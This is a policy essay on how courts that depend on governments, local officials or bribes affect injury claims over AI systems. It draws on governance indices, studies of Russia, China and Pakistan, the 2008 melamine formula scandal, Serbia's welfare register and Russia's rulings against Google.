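Where litigants buy rulings, the outcome depends on who can pay, and the government may not care who wins. A patient suing a rich developer is at a disadvantage, but one suing a small clinic may face a defendant who can't afford the bribe. Such a court might even rule against a minister. Sub-score 7.3 measures this kind of corruption most directly.

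Judges may also depend on local officials, who fund the courthouse, influence appointments or find jobs for judges' relatives. The town's largest employer then becomes very hard to sue. Outsiders may be too easy to sue, because if a local hospital used a foreign company's triage tool carelessly, the judge has a reason to blame the tool. None of the sub-scores isolates local control, and a national average may hide it entirely. A researcher can ask a lawyer whether she would rather sue a local firm at home or in the next province. If she would rather travel, local control is probably a problem, and moving cases to another court may solve much of it.

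Intimidation also works on honest judges. A company's security men, a criminal gang or an official may threaten the judge, the claimant or the expert witness. This is the hardest kind of dependence to measure, because frightened people do not file claims and so court records show no sign of it. Sub-score 8.5 of the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, on corruption in criminal justice, covers criminal organisations' influence over police, prosecutors and judges. A better sign of intimidation may be a well-known type of harm that nobody sues over.

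Slow or expensive courts are a different problem from courts that are not independent. The United States ranked 112th of 143 countries in 2025 on how easily people can reach and afford civil justice, down more than 40 places since 2015, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (2025). American judges mostly decide cases on their merits, but many people cannot afford to go to court. Legal aid, lower fees and simpler procedures would help in such a country. Where the government directs judges, the same reforms would mostly bring more people before judges who will rule against them.

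A case may be delayed because the court is understaffed or because the judge does not want to rule against a powerful firm. The assessor can tell which by comparing similar claims in the same court. If every injury case takes six years, the court probably needs more staff, but if only cases against one hospital chain take that long and the others take one year, someone is probably protecting the chain.

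### Go through the likely AI cases

The next step is to list the AI systems that people in the country already use, or soon will, and imagine each one hurting somebody. For each case, the assessor should ask who the defendant would be, how much it could lose, and whether the state owns, uses or promotes the system.

| Case | Likely defendant | What it could lose | The state's interest | Outlook in a dependent court |
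|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot promises a €400 refund that the shop refuses to pay | A retailer | €400 | None | Often fair |
| A private clinic's triage tool sends home a patient with a heart attack | The clinic and the developer | Hundreds of thousands of euros | Little | Poor if rulings are for sale, otherwise fairly good |
| A driverless bus hits a cyclist in the city where its maker is the largest employer | The maker | Its bus contracts | The city promotes it | Poor in that city, perhaps fair elsewhere |
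| The same triage tool does the same thing in a state hospital | The hospital and its supplier | Claims from every hospital that uses the tool | The health ministry bought it | Poor if the government directs judges |
| Police arrest the wrong man because of a face recognition match | The police | A modest sum | The police use it and want to keep using it | Poor, even for a small claim |

When estimating what a defendant could lose, the assessor should count every similar claim that might follow. If the shop's chatbot made the same promise to 50,000 customers, the first €400 case could lead to claims totalling €20 million.

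When the state is involved, the size of a claim is a poor guide to how much pressure the court will face. A man whom the police wrongly arrested because of an AI system's error may want only a few thousand euros, but his lawyer will ask how often the system makes mistakes, and the police may want to keep that secret. The kind of pressure also depends on whether the state owns the developer, uses the system or promotes the company. A state that owns the developer loses money when the developer pays damages, while one that only uses the system risks embarrassment. A government that has named a company as its national AI champion may see the lawsuit as an attack on its industrial policy, even if it owns no shares.

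National averages are most misleading about cases against powerful defendants. Suppose a court decides 990 routine cases a year and 10 against powerful defendants. It decides 95 per cent of the routine cases fairly, but only 10 per cent of the others. Overall, 94 per cent of its decisions are fair, and its users would rate it well in a survey. But if the dangerous AI systems belong to powerful defendants, the court would fail nine out of ten of the people those systems hurt. The same problem affects any survey that mostly reaches people with ordinary disputes.

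### Kenya, China and the United States

The three countries below have very different courts. Their ranks come from the World Justice Project's country releases. Each rank covers a whole factor, which averages several sub-scores, so the ranks can help a government decide where to look but are not enough to judge a country's courts. A government should check sub-scores 7.3, 7.4 and 7.6 on the World Justice Project's country pages before it legislates.

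| Factor | Kenya, 2025 (of 143) | China, 2024 (of 142) | United States, 2025 (of 143) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 102 | 95 | 27 |
| Constraints on government | 99 | 132 | 36 |
| Absence of corruption | 137 | 54 | 24 |
| Regulatory enforcement | 99 | 69 | 27 |
| Civil justice | 82 | 70 | 37 |

Kenya's worst rank in the World Justice Project's *Kenya Ranks 102 out of 143* (2025) is for corruption. That factor also covers ministers, police and legislators, so it does not prove that judges take bribes, and Kenya's much better rank on civil justice suggests that its courts may be less corrupt than the rest of the state. The first thing to check is sub-score 7.3, which measures corruption in civil justice. If it is poor, a customer with a small claim against a lending app would still have a reasonable chance, since bribing a judge would cost the lender more than paying the claim. A claim that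 threatened the lender's whole business would be much riskier. Relying on inspectors instead would not obviously avoid the problem, because Kenya ranks 99th on regulatory enforcement. Kenya's score for freedom from government influence in civil cases also fell in 2025, so claims against public hospitals need to be assessed separately.

China has almost the opposite profile. It does fairly well on corruption and civil justice and very badly on constraints on government, which fits a country where the Communist Party has authority over the courts. A patient who sued an ordinary private clinic over a triage tool might well get a fair decision. That would probably be much less likely if the government were promoting the tool's developer or if the hospital belonged to the state. China's civil justice rank may also overstate the quality of courts in poorer areas, because the household poll behind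 the 2025 edition covered only three of its richest cities. For a claim in a small county town, the assessor needs to know how close the court is to local officials, which the index does not show.

In the United States, the main question is who can get to court. The country ranked 37th on civil justice in 2025 but 112th on access. Larger claims are easier to bring there, whereas in Kenya or China a small claim may be safer. American injury lawyers usually take a share of the award instead of charging a fee in advance, so a woman left unable to work by a triage tool's mistake could probably find one, but somebody who lost $400 to a chatbot's mistake probably could not. The independence of American courts is not guaranteed either. The World Justice Project's *The United States Ranks 27 out of 143* (2025) records declines in the courts' ability to limit the government and in civil courts' freedom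 from government influence, and by October 2026 the country had slipped to 30th overall. A claim against a federal agency, or against a developer that the White House favours, therefore raises the same questions about independence as it would in any other country.

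## How injured people fare in dependent courts

The indices are based mostly on opinions. Rulings are better evidence, and a few governments have changed who controls their judges, which lets researchers compare rulings from before and after the change. The main studies, which cover Russia, China and Pakistan, examine cases involving companies, creditors and people in dispute with the state. None of the large studies looks separately at people who sue over an injury, so the findings apply to a patient only to the extent that her claim resembles the cases studied.

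### What liability achieves under independent courts

Even where judges are independent, most people injured by negligence get nothing. The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined the records of 30,000 randomly chosen patients who stayed in New York hospitals in 1984. Only one in fifteen of those injured by negligence received compensation, and five-sixths of the cases that ended in payment showed no evidence of negligence.

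Kessler (2010), in the introduction to a book comparing regulation with lawsuits, reviews this study and others on whether lawsuits make products and services safer. Most found little effect. A 1991 collection on aviation, medicines, cars and chemicals concluded that regulation and bad publicity gave firms much stronger reasons to be careful than lawsuits did. In 1988 the United States sharply reduced vaccine makers' liability and set up a compensation programme instead. Vaccine prices fell, and safety did not change. When states capped damages, hospitals spent less on elderly heart patients, who did no worse.

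Later evidence is more favorable to lawsuits. Zabinski and Black (2022) found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* that after five states capped damages between 2003 and 2005, hospital care there gradually became less safe than in states without new caps.

All these studies measure fairly small changes. A cap trims the largest awards but leaves hospitals liable, and vaccine makers still needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration after 1988. The studies therefore can't show what a firm would do if it expected never to pay, as a well-connected firm does in a dependent court. They do suggest that prevention falls less without working liability than the theory implies, as long as firms fear inspectors or newspapers, but many governments that control the courts also control the newspapers.

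### Russian governors and insolvent firms

In the late 1990s, Russia's commercial courts were formally independent of regional politicians because they belonged to the federal state. But federal money ran short, and regional governors often paid the judges' bonuses and helped their careers. *Capture of Bankruptcy* (Lambert-Mogiliansky, Sonin and Zhuravskaya, 2000) examines how this affected a new bankruptcy law.

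The law, which took effect in March 1998, followed Western models. A creditor could start proceedings over a debt of less than $5,000 that was three months overdue. The judge then chose between liquidation and "external management", in which an appointed manager was supposed to reorganise the firm. The judge could overrule the creditors and could appoint someone from the old management as the external manager.

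In the paper's model, a governor could exploit this discretion by taking payments from a firm's manager and steering the judge, so that the manager keeps control while outside creditors go unpaid. The governor may even block a manager who wants to make the firm solvent, because a solvent firm no longer needs protection and stops paying for it.

To test the model, the economists combined lists of bankruptcies between 1997 and mid-1999 with census data on firms that produced 85 per cent of Russia's industrial output. They asked which characteristics of firms and regions, mostly measured in 1996, predicted external management and which predicted liquidation. If judges had responded only to insolvency, the same regional conditions should have made both procedures more likely, or both less likely. Instead, external management was more common and liquidation less common where the governor was strong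 and on bad terms with Moscow. Firms in external management produced five times as much as the average firm, while liquidated firms produced a third of the average. A sample of 87 firms showed no sign that external management led to restructuring.

The team's published article, *Are Russian Commercial Courts Biased?* (2007), also compared regions by the quality of their judges. Reorganised firms grew more slowly than firms outside bankruptcy in regions with poor judges, but did better in regions with good ones. Good judges could therefore make the same law work, although their quality mattered most where the governor was popular.

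These are debts, but an injured person who wins in court also becomes a creditor. If the developer of the triage tool went bankrupt before a captured court, the woman's award would be in the same position as a Moscow bank's loan. Shvets (2013), in *Judicial institutions and firms' external finance*, studied loans to 11,000 Russian firms between 1996 and 2002 and found that creditors lent less where they would have had to rely on courts whose decisions more often went to appeal. A bank can protect itself this way beforehand, but a patient with chest pain has to deal with the hospital even if she distrusts the local court.

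Bribery distorts rulings in a different direction from political control. Szakonyi and Gans-Morse (2024) used income and asset declarations to estimate how corrupt 366 commercial judges in and around Moscow were. Because courts there assign cases at random, they could compare how different judges handled similar disputes across more than 400,000 cases from 2011 to 2018. Corrupt judges were much more likely to rule for private firms against government agencies, and their decisions were of lower legal quality. This is a problem for regulation as well as liability, because a judge may cancel a fine that an inspector imposed correctly.

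### China takes its courts away from local officials

The largest body of evidence comes from China. Before 2014, county and city governments approved their own courts' budgets and made the final decision on judges' promotions. A company that sued another usually had to do so in the defendant's home court. In a survey by the Supreme People's Court, 68 per cent of local judges named local protectionism as the main reason for biased rulings.

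From 2014, China moved control of local courts' money and personnel up to provincial governments, one group of courts at a time. More than 70 per cent of its roughly 3,500 local courts had made the change by the end of 2021. In *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared reformed courts with those not yet reformed. They collected 133 million judgments from 2014 to 2021 and identified more than six million suits between firms. Since the loser normally pays the court fees, they measured each side's success by the share of the fees that the judge charged to its opponent.

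Before the reform, local defendants won about 45 per cent of the time against plaintiffs from elsewhere. Afterwards this fell by 3.3 percentage points, or 7.3 per cent. The effect was about the same in contract and non-contract disputes, and injury claims are usually non-contract disputes.

The reform's effects varied widely among litigants. The win rate fell by 15.8 per cent for defendants with county or city government contracts, but did not change detectably for those with provincial or central government contracts. The reform also helped plaintiffs from elsewhere in the province (5.3 points) much more than plaintiffs from other provinces (1.8 points). Provincial governments apparently continued some of the favouritism that local officials had shown.

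Liu and colleagues found that, in suits filed in the six months before a court's reform, the same judge favoured local firms less in rulings made just after the reform than in those made just before. Judges also became 24.7 per cent more likely to grant outside plaintiffs' requests to examine evidence or call an expert. Both findings suggest that the reform did not simply let judges sell rulings to both sides. A judge who quietly refuses requests for evidence or experts can do more damage to the claim of the woman in the triage case than to a supplier's debt claim. She needs the developer's logs and test results, while the supplier may need little more than a contract and an invoice.

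Win rates leave out people who never sue. After the reform, suits by outside firms against local ones rose by 6.3 per cent, and the plaintiffs tended to be smaller and their opponents larger than before. Small firms had presumably thought it pointless to sue large local ones. If a claimant's chance of winning rises from 55 to 58.3 per cent, a €500,000 claim becomes worth only €16,500 more on average, but the gain could be far greater for someone who would otherwise not have sued.

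The reform's effect on local people is harder to determine. Local defendants won against local plaintiffs as often after the reform as before. Courts may have treated disputes between local firms fairly all along, or well-connected local firms may have beaten unconnected ones both before and after the reform, as defendants in some cases and plaintiffs in others, so that the bias averaged out. A patient who sues her own town's hospital is also a local plaintiff facing a local defendant, and the win rates do not show which explanation is right.

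In *Cronies in the Courtroom*, Cai, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a larger improvement from a different reform. They analysed 1.57 million judgments in suits between Chinese companies from 2014 to 2019. Companies connected to a city's Party leaders won more often, and the researchers could isolate the effect because companies gained or lost connections when leaders moved. The introduction of circuit courts, which are regional branches of the Supreme People's Court, cut connected companies' advantage by two-thirds.

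China's judicial reforms under Xi Jinping loosened local control of the courts without making judges independent. The China Story's *Judicial (In)dependence Under Xi* argues that, taken together, the reforms tightened the Party-state's control. Judges gained more power to decide cases themselves, but they became responsible for their decisions for life and owed loyalty to the Party as an institution instead of to individual supervisors. This probably helps people injured by AI when the company they sue is protected by a mayor, but not when it is protected by officials in Beijing. Researchers will find this harder to check because in 2024 the authorities replaced the public database of judgments with an internal one.

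### Pakistan changes who picks the judges

In 2010 Pakistan moved the power to appoint high court judges from the president to a commission of senior judges, without changing the judges' budgets. In a random sample of about 8,500 cases from 1986 to 2019, the state won about half of the cases before the reform and about 40 per cent of those after it (Mehmood 2021, *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges*).

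Pakistan also moved from military to civilian rule in these years, so the fall in the state's wins alone proves little. Mehmood therefore used the rule that high court judges must retire at 62. Some groups of judges happened to have several members turn 62 in 2010, and so received more of the new appointees than others. Where the share of new appointees rose by 10 per cent, the state's wins fell by about 2 percentage points. Hashimoto, Park and Wu reran the analysis in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"* and found no serious errors.

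The study includes no claims between private parties, because the state was a party to every case, but the pattern in its results is still informative. The change came from politically sensitive disputes over land and human rights. In ordinary criminal cases such as theft and minor fraud, the method of appointment made no difference. The new judges ruled for the government more often when its opponent was a large corporation, which suggests that they had not simply shifted their loyalty to another powerful party. They also worked faster, which would help any claimant.

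### Countries compared by economic growth

Comparisons between countries are the least direct evidence on injury claims. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (Feld and Voigt, 2003) found a link between de facto judicial independence and economic growth in 57 countries. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (Voigt, Gutmann and Feld, 2014) confirmed the link using data on up to 104 countries and their growth from 1990 to 2008. Countries whose judges became more independent in practice also grew faster, and the link was about as strong in poor countries as in rich ones.

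Rafael La Porta and three co-authors studied 71 countries in *Judicial Checks and Balances* (2004) and found that those with more independent judges tended to have stronger property rights and lighter regulation of business.

These studies provide little evidence about an injured patient's chances in court. Voigt and colleagues score only the highest court, whereas most injury claims begin and end in a lower court. Judicial independence may also be partly a result of fast growth, not only a cause of it. A government can cite these studies as a reason to make its judges independent, but it should not use them to predict whether a hospital will compensate a patient harmed by a faulty triage tool.

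### Fair courts for ordinary disputes

Governments that keep judges dependent usually still want courts that work. *Rule by Law* (2008), Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa's edited collection on courts under authoritarian governments, gives several reasons. Courts reassure investors, make a government look legitimate, and help it keep its own officials in line, sideline opponents and distance itself from unpopular policies. A government needs obedient judges to sideline opponents, but investors want judges who get ordinary cases right.

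Ernst Fraenkel, a lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, described a similar arrangement in *The Dual State* (1941). Nazi Germany's courts went on applying the civil code to debts, leases and contracts, in what he called the normative state. In the prerogative state, officials did as they liked, and they alone decided what belonged to it. Jewish litigants lost the protection of ordinary law even in ordinary cases. Scholars of Chinese law have since used Fraenkel's idea to explain how China's courts could become more professional in commercial disputes while the Party kept control of political ones.

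The statistics partly support the view that dependent courts can handle ordinary cases well. In Pakistan, who appointed the judges made no difference in routine criminal trials, and Liu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that Chinese courts play a useful economic role without being independent. In Russia, though, governors interfered even in bankruptcies, which are ordinary commercial matters, when the firm was big enough to be worth protecting.

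Injured patients in China do not always lose, either. Benjamin Liebman, a law professor at Columbia University, found in *Malpractice Mobs* (2013) that relatives of dead or injured patients often protested at hospitals, sometimes violently. Hospitals settled for more than a court would have awarded, and the threat of unrest also influenced judges. A court's lack of independence can therefore help patients when officials fear protests. But hospitals that pay according to the size of the protest learn to manage protests, and a family with a strong case may get less than one with a weak case if it does not protest as much.

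The dual state is an imperfect guide for legislators because officials can move a dispute from the ordinary category to the political one at any time, even after people have been hurt.

### The infant formula of 2008

Sanlu, a dairy company in the northern Chinese city of Shijiazhuang, was one of the country's biggest makers of infant formula. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company, owned 43 per cent of it. Some suppliers watered down their milk, then added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, because the standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen. Melamine can cause kidney stones in babies.

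Sanlu had received complaints about its formula by December 2007. The company told the city government on 2 August 2008, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened, and the city did not tell the province until 9 September. By then Fonterra had alerted the New Zealand government, which had alerted Beijing. Sanlu recalled the formula on 11 September. Inspectors found melamine in the products of 22 companies, and the health ministry eventually counted nearly 300,000 sick children and six deaths.

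These claims had advantages that most AI claims would lack. The whole country knew about the harm, hospitals examined children free of charge, and the chemical linked the illness to the product. The claims failed because courts would not accept them. More than a hundred lawyers volunteered to represent families, but justice officials pressed them to drop the cases, and some did. The law gave courts seven days to accept or reject a claim, but courts in several provinces took the parents' papers and did neither, which left the parents with no rejection to appeal against.

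In January 2009 lawyers took a claim for 213 families directly to the Supreme People's Court. They asked for about 36.8 million yuan, or roughly 173,000 yuan (then about $25,000) per family. The court did not take the case.

The government had meanwhile arranged a compensation plan, for which the 22 companies paid about 1.1 billion yuan. Sanlu was by far the largest contributor.

| Harm to the child | Payment in yuan | Approximate value in 2008 |
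|---|---|---|
| Death | 200,000 | $29,000 |
| Severe illness, such as acute kidney failure | 30,000 | $4,400 |
| Milder illness | 2,000 | $290 |

About 200 million yuan of the total went into a fund to treat related illnesses until the children turned 18, which the youngest did in 2026. In January 2009 the dairy industry's association announced that the families of 262,662 children had accepted payment. That is about nine in ten of the sick children, compared with the one in fifteen patients injured by negligence in New York who received anything. The plan was quick, and parents did not have to prove that anyone had been careless. It was also cheap for the industry, which contributed an average of about 3,700 yuan per sick child. Most families received 2,000 yuan.

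After most families had accepted compensation, a court in Shijiazhuang agreed in March 2009 to hear a few claims, but Sanlu was already bankrupt. When the bankruptcy ended that November, ordinary creditors received nothing, so even a parent who won against Sanlu could collect nothing from it.

The authorities punished the people responsible severely. In January 2009 a court in Shijiazhuang sentenced Tian Wenhua, who had chaired Sanlu, to life in prison, and sentenced to death two men who had made or sold the contaminated ingredients. The state executed both men that November. It is therefore unlikely that officials prevented civil trials to protect Sanlu. More probably, they wanted to decide for themselves how much the families received and how much the public learned about the delay in Shijiazhuang. A civil trial would have given control of both to 300,000 families and their lawyers. India's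 government also took over the victims' claims after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, although its courts were far more independent than China's.

Prosecutions probably frightened dairy executives more than damages would have, but dangerous formula left over from 2008 turned up again in 2010.

Parents who kept seeking redress took serious risks. Zhao Lianhai, whose son had fallen ill, set up a website where families could share information and organise. Police detained him in November 2009, and a Beijing court sentenced him a year later to two and a half years in prison for disturbing public order. The authorities released him on medical parole soon afterwards. Guo Li, another father, rejected the standard payment and negotiated with the maker of his daughter's formula. When he asked for more money, the company accused him of extortion, and a court in Guangdong sentenced him to five years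 in prison. He served the full sentence before the province's high court acquitted him in 2017.

Lawyers who helped the families also suffered. The Open Constitution Initiative, a legal aid group that had helped some of them, lost its registration in July 2009 after the tax authorities imposed a large fine. The group worked on many sensitive cases, so the formula claims were probably only part of the reason.

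### Which claims survive

A single family that sued over a child's kidney stones in 2007 might well have had an ordinary consumer case, but hundreds of thousands of families with the same kind of harm became a threat to public order. The size of one claim therefore matters less than whether the defendant has a powerful patron and how many others could bring the same claim.

Ordinary claims against defendants without political connections have a reasonable chance. A claim against a town's biggest employer does better in a court that the town does not control, but moving the case is unlikely to help against a developer backed by the national government. Claims shared by thousands of people are the most vulnerable, because officials can keep courts from accepting any of them, however strong the evidence is.

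Software often harms many people in the same way, because every hospital that uses the same triage tool gets the same mistakes. The first patients to sue may win, since nobody yet sees that their cases are part of a larger pattern, and people may conclude from these cases that the country's liability law works.

Suppose the tool injures 1,000 people and each loses €50,000. The courts hear the first 20 claims and award full damages. Then the government stops the lawsuits and has the developer pay the other 980 people €1,000 each. In total, the developer pays €1.98 million for €50 million of harm. If it could have prevented all the injuries by spending €5 million on tests, it saved money by not running them.

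## When the state is the defendant or backs the claimant

In most of the cases above, one private party sued another. But governments also use AI, for example to check welfare claims or recognise faces in a crowd, and people harmed by these systems have to sue the state. A government may also support the claimant, and a court that obeys the government may then make a company pay even if the company did nothing wrong.

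### Annulment and damages

Suppose a welfare office uses software to compare benefit records with bank data. The software wrongly classifies a one-off insurance payment as salary, and the office stops a mother's benefit. She can ask a court to annul the decision through what lawyers call administrative review. The court examines whether the office had the legal power to stop the benefit, followed the required steps and had enough evidence. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If she wins, the office must restore the benefit or decide again. A developer can also seek administrative review if a ministry refuses it a licence.

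Administrative review can also spare the mother from proving how the software works. China Daily's *Improved law made it easier to sue government entities* describes a man named Bao, who sought more than 13,000 yuan from the government and lost in 1988. Judges found that citizens had great difficulty collecting evidence of official mistakes, and lawmakers then put the burden of proof on the government. Under such a rule, an office that can't explain why its software flagged her should lose.

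Annulment does not compensate her if she lost her flat while the benefit was stopped. She would need damages, which many states restrict through state immunity, a rule that protects governments from some or all claims for money. The American Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, for example, lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence but exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. An agency could argue that buying a face recognition system with a known error rate was such a decision. Abolishing immunity would help little where judges almost always side with the state. Some people have instead sued the suppliers of surveillance technology in foreign courts.

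### Suing the government in China

China's Administrative Litigation Law, in force since 1990, lets people sue government bodies. Filing usually costs 50 yuan, about $7. *The Rise of the Chinese Judiciary and Its Limits* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) analysed more than 1.6 million court documents from 2014 to 2020. Accepted cases rose by 79 per cent over those years, mainly because a reform required courts to register claims they had previously turned away. Plaintiffs' win rate rose from 33.2 to 42.2 per cent.

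People did better in routine matters than against the police. The last column below gives an example of an AI system that might lead to each kind of case.

| Type of case | Plaintiffs' win rate, 2014 | Plaintiffs' win rate, 2020 | Possible AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine matters, such as pensions and permits | 37.8% | 45.1% | Software that calculates pensions |
| Land seizures and police penalties | 25.5% | 38.4% | Automated valuation of a house the state is taking |
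| Police penalties alone | 13.7% | 19.8% | Cameras that match faces to a list of suspects |
| Police detention alone | 9.6% | 14.9% | Software that predicts who will cause unrest |

Plaintiffs rarely won political cases. They won only one of 61 judgments in cases that mentioned freedom of speech, and they won it because the police had broken a procedural rule. Courts do not review the Communist Party's decisions, and local officials increasingly issue decisions jointly with the Party to avoid review.

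The win rates also overstate plaintiffs' chances. They leave out cases that courts dismissed on procedural grounds and count a plaintiff as the winner if the court upheld any of her claims. Judges also increasingly avoided the substance of the dispute. They cited a procedural violation in 62.3 per cent of the government's losses in 2014 and 74.9 per cent in 2020. A man detained after a camera misidentified him might win because the police never let him respond, without the court asking how often the camera is wrong. The police could then follow the correct procedure and go on using the camera.

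When people who had lost land asked for a specific sum, courts granted only 2.8 per cent of the claims in 2014 and 7.7 per cent in 2020. If a court overturns a police detention, the compensation usually comes out of the police's own budget, which gives the police a reason to be careful but also to put pressure on the judge.

Some of the improvement came from changing which court hears the case. Before the reform, anyone suing a county government had to do so in that county's own court. From 2014, many areas sent these cases to a court in another county in the same prefecture, the next level of government up. *Suing the government under weak rule of law* (Cao, Liu and Zhou, 2023) compared 62,392 cases from 2,000 counties, only some of which made the change. The change raised the government's chance of losing by 3.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 41 per cent. The improvement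 took about eight months to appear and was still there three years later. Individuals benefited more than firms.

Some prefectures sent every case to one county's court, so that county's government still faced its own judges, although the rest of the 2014 reform applied there too. That government's chance of losing did not rise, which suggests that plaintiffs elsewhere gained because the judges no longer depended on the officials they were judging.

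Cao and colleagues found no clear effect from moving control of court budgets and staff up to the provinces, the reform that reduced favouritism towards local companies. A legislature that wants fairer challenges to local governments' algorithms may therefore do better to send the cases to another county than to change who pays the judges. Transferring cases has limits, though, because both counties answer to the same prefecture, and the effect was weaker when people sued the county government itself instead of one of its departments.

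### When judges go too far

A government that allows people to sue it can later stop allowing it. *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007), by the political scientist Tamir Moustafa, describes the history of Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court, which President Anwar Sadat set up in 1979, partly to convince investors that the state would no longer seize their property. The court protected property owners, as the government had hoped, but it also struck down election laws, which led to the dissolution of parliament in 1987 and 1990. In 2000 it required judges to supervise voting. It was more cautious about security, and did not stop the government from trying civilians in military courts.

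In 2001 President Hosni Mubarak appointed a chief justice from outside Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court, who brought in new judges, and the court became much less willing to challenge the government. The court had been cautious in security cases, but this did not protect it once its rulings threatened the government's control of elections.

A government may accept court rulings that correct its pension software, since they make its administration work better. But it may soon replace judges who order the police to stop using AI to track protesters.

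### Serbia's welfare register

Serbia's Social Card, in operation since March 2022, is a national register of people who receive or apply for welfare. It flags people whose income or assets appear to have risen. It processes 135 items of personal data, according to *The Initiative for the Constitutional Review of the Law on Social Card* by the A 11 Initiative, a human rights group. The group asked the Constitutional Court to review the law in April 2022. Amnesty International (2023) and seven other organisations supported the challenge with a legal opinion, in which they argued that the system violated privacy, lacked transparency and had too few safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

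The court had still not ruled by June 2026, according to A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out*. The group reports that more than 60,000 people lost their benefits in the register's first four years, but that people filed only 1,818 appeals, about 3 per cent of that number. The benefit is worth roughly €100 a month, too little to pay for a lawyer. Recipients often do not know their rights, and the government has not published the algorithm. In *The continuing saga*, A 11 Initiative says it is waiting for the ministry's third decision on its request for the source code.

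These figures do not show how many decisions were wrong. Some people must have lost benefits because they found work, and officials attribute the fall in recipients to a stronger economy, according to Oman Observer's *The poorest miss out in digital system*. An independent expert with access to the algorithm and a sample of cases could find out who is right. The court could order this, but the system continues to run while the court delays.

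A court's failure to rule is also harder to criticise than a bad judgment, because it offers no reasoning to attack and never appears in statistics on who wins. Difficult technology does not fully explain the delay, since a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that looked for likely welfare fraud, in 2020, about two years after campaigners sued.

A narrower challenge recently succeeded in Republika Srpska, one of neighbouring Bosnia's two self-governing parts, where a man from Banja Luka contested the rulebook for a similar welfare database. The constitutional court there found that the finance ministry had no legal basis for it, according to Klix.ba's *Banjalučanin osporio pravilnik o socijalnoj karti i dobio pred Ustavnim sudom* (2026). The ministry had wanted to know even what floor people lived on and whether they were married (Slobodna Bosna's *ŠAMAR VLASTIMA RS-a* (2026)).

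To uphold the Serbian challenge, the court would have to strike down a law that parliament passed, whereas the Bosnian court only had to decide whether a ministry had exceeded its powers. Where courts are not independent, claimants may do better to start with a challenge like the Bosnian one. But the government can often get around a ruling against a ministry by passing a law that gives the ministry the missing power.

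Legislators can also make court delays less harmful to people who rely on benefits by requiring payments to continue until an official has checked the software's finding and explained it to the recipient. The government, rather than the recipient's family, would then bear the cost of a slow court.

### Google in Russia

In *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights examined two series of cases in which Russian courts penalised Google, one over videos that it would not remove from YouTube and the other over television channels that it had blocked.

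A law in force since January 2021 allows Russia's telecommunications regulator to seek large fines from platforms that keep content it wants removed. Google LLC, the American company that operates YouTube, removed some videos but kept political ones, including a video supporting the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In December 2021 a Moscow magistrate fined the company 7.2 billion roubles, about €87 million. This was 5 per cent of the combined Russian revenue of four Google companies. Only Google LLC was a party to the case, and its own share was 40 million roubles. The next July, the same court imposed another 21 billion roubles because Google had not blocked reports on the invasion of Ukraine.

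The other series began with Tsargrad, a television channel whose owner was under Western sanctions for supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine. Google suspended the channel's accounts in 2020, and Tsargrad sued. Its contracts with Google required it to sue in California or England, but a Moscow court took the case under a new law on disputes involving sanctioned Russians. It ordered Google to restore the accounts or pay 100,000 roubles a day, doubling every week without limit.

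Tsargrad had earned about 24,400 roubles a day from advertising. A penalty that grows this way exceeds a year of that income within four weeks and reaches about 730 billion roubles in twenty. An appeal court capped the penalty at 1 billion roubles, but for only nine months.

Google restored the accounts the day after it learned of the appeal ruling, but without the tools for earning advertising revenue. The bailiff enforcing the judgment appointed an expert without telling Google. The expert concluded in one day that Google had not fully complied, and the bailiff then transferred a billion roubles from Google's Russian subsidiary to Tsargrad. The channel announced that it would use the money to support the invasion. More than twenty similar claims followed, mostly from state-owned or state-linked channels, and all but two succeeded.

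Google's Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in June 2022. Google moved many of its employees abroad, mostly to the United Arab Emirates, and dismissed those who would not go, according to CNews' *Экс-главу российского Google оштрафовали на 160 миллиардов* (2026).

In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression and its right to a reasoned judgment. Russia, which had ceased to be a party to the European human rights convention in 2022, took no part in the proceedings, and its courts still ruled against Google afterwards. In November 2026 a Moscow court held three foreign Google companies liable for the Russian subsidiary's debts of 91.5 quintillion roubles (Vedomosti's *Google ответит по долгам российского «Гугла» на 91,5 квинтиллиона рублей* (2026)). That is thousands of times the world's annual economic output.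 The court will set the final amount later. CNews reports that it also ordered a former director to pay about 160 billion roubles personally.

No company could pay the larger sum, but Russia did collect what it could. By October 2026, Google's bankrupt Russian subsidiary had paid about 16.8 billion roubles in fines that courts had imposed on Google LLC (RT's *Российский «Гугл» выплатил 16,8 млрд рублей штрафов* (2026)). Russia has continued to impose fines on Google, including one of 3.8 million roubles on 2 December (Lenta.ru's *Google оштрафовали в России* (2026)).

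### Why such judgments do not make AI safer

Suppose a foreign developer earns €30 million a year from its triage tool in a country, before paying for tests and claims. Tests cost €4 million. Claims from injured patients cost €5 million if the developer runs the tests and €20 million if it does not. It keeps €21 million with the tests and €10 million without them, so it runs them.

Now suppose the government is hostile to the developer's home country, and the developer expects another €25 million a year in penalties whether or not it runs the tests. It would lose €4 million with the tests and €15 million without them, so its best choice is to leave. A domestic developer with friends in the health ministry takes over the hospital contracts and skips the tests, because it expects to pay injured patients nothing. The figures are invented, but they show how a country can impose heavy penalties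 and end up with a more dangerous product.

Political judgments can also hurt ordinary claimants, because a company that withdraws its assets to escape them puts those assets beyond the reach of patients with honest claims. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's penalties made it unfeasible for Google to keep a subsidiary or seizable property there. A company may instead look for protection outside the courts, as Chevron did when it used arbitration to fight an Ecuadorian pollution judgment.

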